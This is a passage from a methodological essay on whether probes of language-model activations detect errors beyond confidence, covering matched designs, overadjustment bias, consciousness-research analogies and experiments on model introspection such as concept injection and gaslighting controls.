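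The same activations predicted correctness poorly, with an AUROC of 0.59 compared with 0.62 for output confidence. The part of the correctness probe's score that the two confidence measures could not account for predicted abstention no better than chance (0.51). Kumaran and colleagues conclude that abstention depends on confidence signals and not on privileged access to whether the answer is right.

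That test could have missed a real signal, because a probe at 0.59 captures little about correctness. The test also used activations from before the model answered. If a model detects errors by checking an answer it has already given, the evidence would appear in later activations.

The activations predicted abstention beyond both confidence measures, with an AUROC of 0.77. Adding question difficulty and other controls lowered this only to 0.75. Kumaran and colleagues don't know what this extra information is, but it gives a third possible explanation for a successful error probe, besides error and confidence. Models abstain more often when they are wrong, so a probe could predict errors by detecting the model's tendency to abstain.

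In a later study, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) looked at activations after the answer. Models answered a question, stated their confidence, and later decided whether to show the answer to a user or withhold it. Across four models and two benchmarks, confidence stated as one of ten verbal labels predicted that decision better than it predicted correctness, by 0.05 to 0.26 in AUROC. After Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence shared with output confidence, the remainder still predicted the decision but was close to chance for correctness.

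In two Gemma models, activations recorded after an answer could be used to predict whether the model would later stand by it. The direction for this decision was roughly at right angles to the direction for correctness, so a probe could in principle detect errors without also picking up the decision. To check that a probe does this, a researcher could ask the model whether it would stand by each answer, then compare right and wrong answers matched on both that decision and output confidence.

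### What each comparison left free

| Comparison | Held fixed | Left free |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues: uncertain and confident correct answers | Whether the answer was right | Performance capacity, question content |
| Patel and colleagues: wrong and right confident answers | Entropy, to within a quarter of all answers | Smaller differences in entropy, stated confidence, question content |
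| Kumaran and colleagues: high- and low-confidence correct answers | Whether the answer was right, balance of option numbers | Performance capacity, question content, tendency to abstain |

Only the second comparison is meant to equate confidence. Patel and colleagues could make it more rigorous with the data they have by pairing answers on MMLU subject as well as confidence, and by correcting for the number of features tested.

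Kumaran and colleagues already have a way to hold the question fixed when building the steering vector. To estimate difficulty, they ran Gemma 20 times on each question with the options in different orders. For some questions, Gemma should be right under two of these orders but much more confident under one than the other. They could build the vector from such pairs, so that each comparison is between two runs on the same question.

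## What a difference between matched groups can establish

If a probe separates right answers from wrong ones at equal confidence, on new questions and with enough errors to rule out chance, the result supports the conclusion that the probe detects something besides the confidence the researcher measured. It does not by itself support the stronger conclusions that the probe detects something besides confidence of any kind, that the model has a separate mechanism for detecting errors, or that the model represents its own state.

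### Four conclusions of increasing strength

To conclude that the probe detects something besides measured confidence, the researcher only has to check that measured confidence no longer predicts correctness within the matched groups. This conclusion is modest, because the probe could be detecting the topic of the question or the wording of a refusal.

To rule out every kind of confidence, a researcher first has to define confidence. If it means whatever in the activations best predicts that an answer is right, then every correctness probe reads confidence by definition. The claim that a probe reads something else can be tested only under a narrower definition, such as whatever drives the model's token probabilities, its stated ratings and its decisions to answer or abstain. The researcher then has to match on all three and show that the probe's score stays the same when several unrelated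 manipulations change confidence at equal accuracy. At least one manipulation should change output confidence, because a change in stated confidence alone may be only a change of criterion. *Criterion placement threatens the construct validity of neural measures of consciousness* examines this problem.

A probe could pass all these tests even if the model had no separate mechanism for detecting errors. Suppose a middle layer estimates how well each step of a calculation went, and later layers reduce those estimates to a single probability for the answer. A probe on the middle layer could separate right from wrong answers at equal output confidence, because the later layers discard detail. The same process would still produce both the probe's score and the output confidence.

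To show that there are two mechanisms, the researcher has to intervene on each. Suppressing the error signal should make the model worse at catching mistakes without changing its confidence, and changing its confidence should not affect the error signal. Finding only one of these effects is weaker evidence. Morales and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Fleming and others, which found that, at equal task performance, the confidence of patients with anterior prefrontal damage distinguished right from wrong answers less well than that of healthy people or patients with temporal lobe damage. The brain could have a separate monitoring system, but the same result could occur if judging one's own answer is a harder use of the same evidence, because a small loss of evidence could then impair the judgment without affecting task performance.

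Concluding that the model represents its own state requires another kind of evidence. A signal can rise whenever a model makes a mistake and still not be about the model. For example, if a model usually got long division wrong, a feature that responded to long division would tend to rise when the model made mistakes.

### The overcontrol objection

Matching can also remove what the researcher wants to study. Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Is Signal Strength a Confound in Consciousness Research?*, makes this objection to experiments that match performance in order to study awareness. He responds to Matthias Michel and Hakwan Lau, who treat signal strength (how well a perceiver can discriminate a stimulus) as a confound. Lau's version of the argument uses performance capacity.

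Michel and Lau agree that researchers shouldn't control for some variables. For example, someone studying whether height helps in basketball shouldn't control for bone length, because being tall largely consists in having long bones. They argue that signal strength is different because it can vary separately from consciousness, as it does in blindsight.

Schwitzgebel replies that height can also change while bone length stays the same. People are 1 to 2 centimeters taller in the morning than at night because the tissue between their bones compresses during the day. A researcher could hold bone length fixed by comparing the same players in the morning and at night, but time of day would then be a confound, and height would vary by only a centimeter or so. Bone length is a component of height even though height can change without it, and signal strength might likewise be a component of consciousness.

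Global workspace theory equates consciousness with availability throughout the brain. If that availability includes being able to discriminate a stimulus, then matching groups on discrimination also matches them on part of consciousness itself. Schwitzgebel adds that researchers can't use performance matching as evidence against the theory, because the method avoids this problem only if the theory is false.

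Michel replied, in the comments under Schwitzgebel's post, that researchers already agree about extreme cases. Nobody would study unconscious vision by having people close their eyes, since that compares conscious vision with no vision. He argues that many masking experiments come close to this because the mask degrades the signal until it is useless. Anyone who accepts that signal strength is a confound in the extreme cases needs a principled reason to deny that it is one in other cases.

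Michel also notes that some differences survive matching. A summary of his paper *Consciousness doesn’t do that* (2026) describes GY, a blindsight patient who was worse at betting on his own accuracy in his blind field than in his sighted field, even when researchers matched his performance across the two. This shows that some of the difference in awareness survives matching, but not that all of it does.

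His other example avoids matching. The task was to report where a stimulus had not appeared. GY did worse than chance in his blind field, and even worse as higher contrast strengthened the signal, which is hard to explain if a stronger signal makes people better at the task. Lu's test had a similar logic because it used answers that a language model had misjudged, so the model's judgment was the opposite of the correct one.

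Lau replies that the field studies subjective experience, which many philosophers define separately from perceptual ability, so counting ability as a component changes the subject. Schwitzgebel agrees that whether to control for ability depends on what is being studied. For example, if education affects income partly by getting people into better occupations, controlling for occupation underestimates the total effect of education, but it is the right way to estimate the effect of education apart from occupation.

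In the same discussion, David Chalmers put the dispute in causal terms. By the standard definition, a variable on the causal path between a cause and its effect is not a confound. He lists seven possible relationships between signal strength and consciousness, and says that blindsight clearly rules out only the one in which they are identical. Michel thinks blindsight also counts against some of the others. If consciousness helped people learn only by strengthening the signal, strong signals shouldn't occur without consciousness. That is a good argument that consciousness isn't the only source of strong signals, but it doesn't show how consciousness and signal strength are related in ordinary vision.

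### When an error signal acts by lowering confidence

The same problem can arise in a language model. Here are two possible causal diagrams:

- weak evidence → wrong answer, and weak evidence → low confidence → high probe score
- wrong answer → error signal → low confidence → answer withheld

In the first diagram, the probe measures confidence, and matching on confidence correctly removes its apparent ability to detect errors. In the second, the model detects its error, and this lowers its confidence. If withholding depends only on confidence, the model withholds right and wrong answers of equal confidence equally often. A researcher who compared only those answers would wrongly conclude that the error signal has no effect on withholding.

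Matching can even hide the signal from a probe that reads it directly. Suppose a model's final confidence, on a log odds scale, is

c = b − s

where b is its initial evidence for the answer and s is the error signal. Among right answers and among wrong answers, b and s vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. The error signal averages higher for wrong answers, and the initial evidence averages higher for right ones. At equal final confidence, the remaining difference in the error signal is

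(difference in s − difference in b) / 2

If the error signal is 1 standard deviation higher for wrong answers, it has these AUROCs for detecting errors:

| Difference in initial evidence | All answers | Equal final confidence | Equal initial evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.76 |

The model has the same error signal in every row. In the middle row, matching on final confidence makes the signal look useless because final confidence already combines it optimally with the initial evidence. A null result from a confidence-matched test may therefore mean that the model fully uses its error signal.

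In the last row, the error signal is usually stronger for right answers than for wrong ones of equal confidence. A right answer there tends to start with strong evidence, so its confidence could match that of a wrong answer only if a false alarm lowered it. A probe trained on these matched answers would learn to treat the error signal as a sign of correctness.

Epidemiologists call this mistake overadjustment bias. In a diagram from *Not always towards the null*, an exposure affects an outcome both directly and through a mediator, a variable on the path between them. Adjusting for the mediator removes the effect that passes through it, so the result no longer estimates the total effect. *Cortisol Co-Secretion and Clinical Usefulness of ACTH Stimulation Test in Primary Aldosteronism* gives a medical example in which hormone disorders raise blood pressure, which contributes to heart disease.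 Controlling for blood pressure leaves out that part of the harm. It can also create a false association, because other things affect both blood pressure and heart disease.

### Deciding whether confidence is a confound or a pathway

The same variable can need controlling for one question and not for another. *The curse of dimensionality*, a paper on risk factors for childhood diarrhea, describes a variable A that affects both Z and an outcome Y, while Z also affects Y. A researcher estimating the effect of Z has to adjust for A. A researcher estimating the total effect of A must not adjust for Z. With an error signal as A, confidence as Z and withholding an answer as Y, this gives a rule for language models:

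| Question | What to do about confidence |
|---|---|
| Does the probe add to what final confidence predicts about correctness? | Match on final confidence. |
| Does the error signal make the model withhold answers? | Match on confidence from before the signal could act, and leave later confidence free. |
| Does confidence make the model withhold answers? | Vary confidence, and match on the error signal. |

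The question about prediction doesn't depend on the direction of causation. Someone who wants a warning system that improves on the model's own confidence should match on final confidence, even if an error signal helped produce that confidence.

For the other two questions, the order of events helps a researcher decide what to match on. If a model gives a short answer and then checks it, the answer's probability comes before the check and the stated confidence comes after. A researcher studying an error signal that arises during the check can match on the answer's probability and should let stated confidence vary. Long solutions are harder, because the model might detect a mistake halfway through and then assign lower probabilities to the tokens that follow. The probability of the whole solution, one of the baselines Yuan and colleagues used, could therefore already reflect the error signal.

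When the order is unclear, the researcher can steer along the signal's direction while keeping the answer fixed. If confidence doesn't change, the signal is probably not on the pathway. If confidence falls, the signal may be on the pathway, but steering along a direction that simply encodes confidence would also lower it. To tell these cases apart, the researcher can change confidence by some other means and check whether the signal changes.

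### Model reports that may not require introspection

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) addresses the strongest of the four conclusions, that a model represents its own state. It sets two conditions for introspection, privileged access and second-order computation. Privileged access requires the model's report to depend on internal states in a way that nobody could recover from the input alone. Second-order computation requires the report to come from a state that represents something about another of the model's states, such as "my answer was produced by guessing".

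This is a demanding notion of introspection. Some philosophers think people learn about their own minds by the same kind of inference they use on others, and a model could more easily meet a standard based on that view.

Singh and colleagues first reexamined a 2025 experiment by Ji-An and others, who had trained a probe on sentences such as "I told my baby I hated her when she cried", labeled by whether they described wrongdoing. Ji-An and others divided the probe's scores into two groups, showed a model example sentences with their group labels, and asked it to label new ones. The model's success seemed to show that it could monitor its own activations, but it could also have succeeded by reading the text, because the groups largely matched whether a sentence described wrongdoing. When Singh and colleagues shuffled the original labels before training the probe, the model did little better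 than it would have by always giving the more common label.

In another version, the labels came from the main directions of variation in the model's activations. A classifier given only the embeddings (each token's representation before the first layer processes it) did at least as well as the model.

They found the same for a 2026 experiment by Steinmetz Yalon and others. Models had to predict how strongly they held a stored fact and how strongly they held a false claim from the prompt, each on a three-level scale. Singh and colleagues' classifier saw only the embeddings of two names, such as "France" and "Rome":

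| | Stored fact: model | Stored fact: classifier | False claim: model | False claim: classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.50 |

The classifiers were trained on 450 examples, while the models were given only 30 in the prompt. The comparison therefore shows that the names contain enough information to do the task this well, but not that the models relied on the names.

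### Telling an intervention from anything unusual

The design of steering experiments addresses privileged access, because the researcher changes the model's activations but not the text. In 2025, Lindsey told Claude models that a researcher might inject "thoughts" into their minds, then added a concept's vector to their activations on some trials. The models sometimes detected the injection and rarely reported one when there was none. However, the model's state was also unusual on every injection trial, so the models could have been reporting either the injection or the unusual state.

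Singh and colleagues separated the two with a third condition, which they call gaslighting. They left the activations alone and put text in the prompt telling the model that it was obsessed with a concept such as sushi. These are the shares of trials on which three models reported an injection when the only other option was that nothing had happened:

| | Nothing done | Vector added | Gaslighting text |
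|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.6% | 35.8% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.0% | 10.9% | 48.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.8% |

Llama reported injections almost as often after the text as after a real injection, and Gemma reported them far more often after the text than after a real injection. But with only two options, "injected" might be a reasonable answer when the text states that the model wants to talk only about sushi.

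Singh and colleagues therefore also let the models report that someone had manipulated the prompt. Under one wording, Llama-3.1-70B reported prompt manipulation (37.6%) almost as often as injection (40.2%) on trials with an added vector. It reported injection on only 17.3% of the gaslighting trials, so its reports did contain some information about which manipulation had taken place. But it reported that nothing had happened on 55% of the gaslighting trials, so the text may simply have affected it less than the vector did.

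The researchers chose the layer and strength at which each model detected injections best, and did not match the two manipulations on how unusual they made the model's state. Someone repeating the experiment could adjust the vector's strength until the model reported something unusual equally often in both conditions, then ask the model which manipulation had occurred. If it could still tell them apart, general sensitivity to anything unusual would be a less likely explanation.

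### What a matched design would need in addition

A matched comparison of right and wrong answers doesn't establish privileged access, even if the answers are matched on confidence. The question and the answer together determine whether the answer is right, so someone with enough knowledge could always tell from the text. A probe also involves no report by the model, since the researcher reads the activations.

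Under a more practical standard, which Singh and colleagues take from Song and others (2025), a model's reports about itself should be more reliable than anything an outsider could produce with equal or less computation. To apply it, a researcher would ask the model which of its equally confident answers are wrong, and compare its reports with predictions from classifiers and similar-sized models that are given only the text.

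Another approach is to ask about something the text can't reveal. Plunkett and others (2025) trained two GPT-4o models to make choices for 100 imaginary people, using random weights for features such as a condo's price. The models' reports of how much each feature mattered correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights that drove their choices. Before this training, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01. This is good evidence of privileged access, but the models might have learned facts about their preferences during training and later recalled them, without monitoring their decisions.

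Second-order computation is harder to establish because every layer of a language model works on the results of earlier layers. A model uses its internal states even to classify the sentiment of a review, which nobody would call introspection. Singh and colleagues also imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations are unusually large. This rule could detect interventions reliably without representing anything as an internal state. They acknowledge that a model could pass their three-condition test in a way like this.

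They suggest three kinds of evidence that would make a stronger case. Matched designs can supply one of them, which is evidence that a signal can be distinguished from the cue that usually triggers it. For an error signal, that cue is most likely low confidence, so the researcher would use both the confidence-matched and the performance-matched design.

The signal should also generalize in the way its supposed meaning implies. If it represents "my answer is wrong", it should rise for mistakes in arithmetic, factual recall and code, including kinds of mistakes that weren't used to train the probe.

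Finally, the model should use the signal as information about its own processing. Raising the signal by steering should make the model hedge, recheck its work or withhold the answer, even though the text is the same. The researcher should not hold the model's final confidence fixed in this test, because the signal may work by lowering it. Singh and colleagues think even all this evidence could be challenged, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes one state a representation of another.
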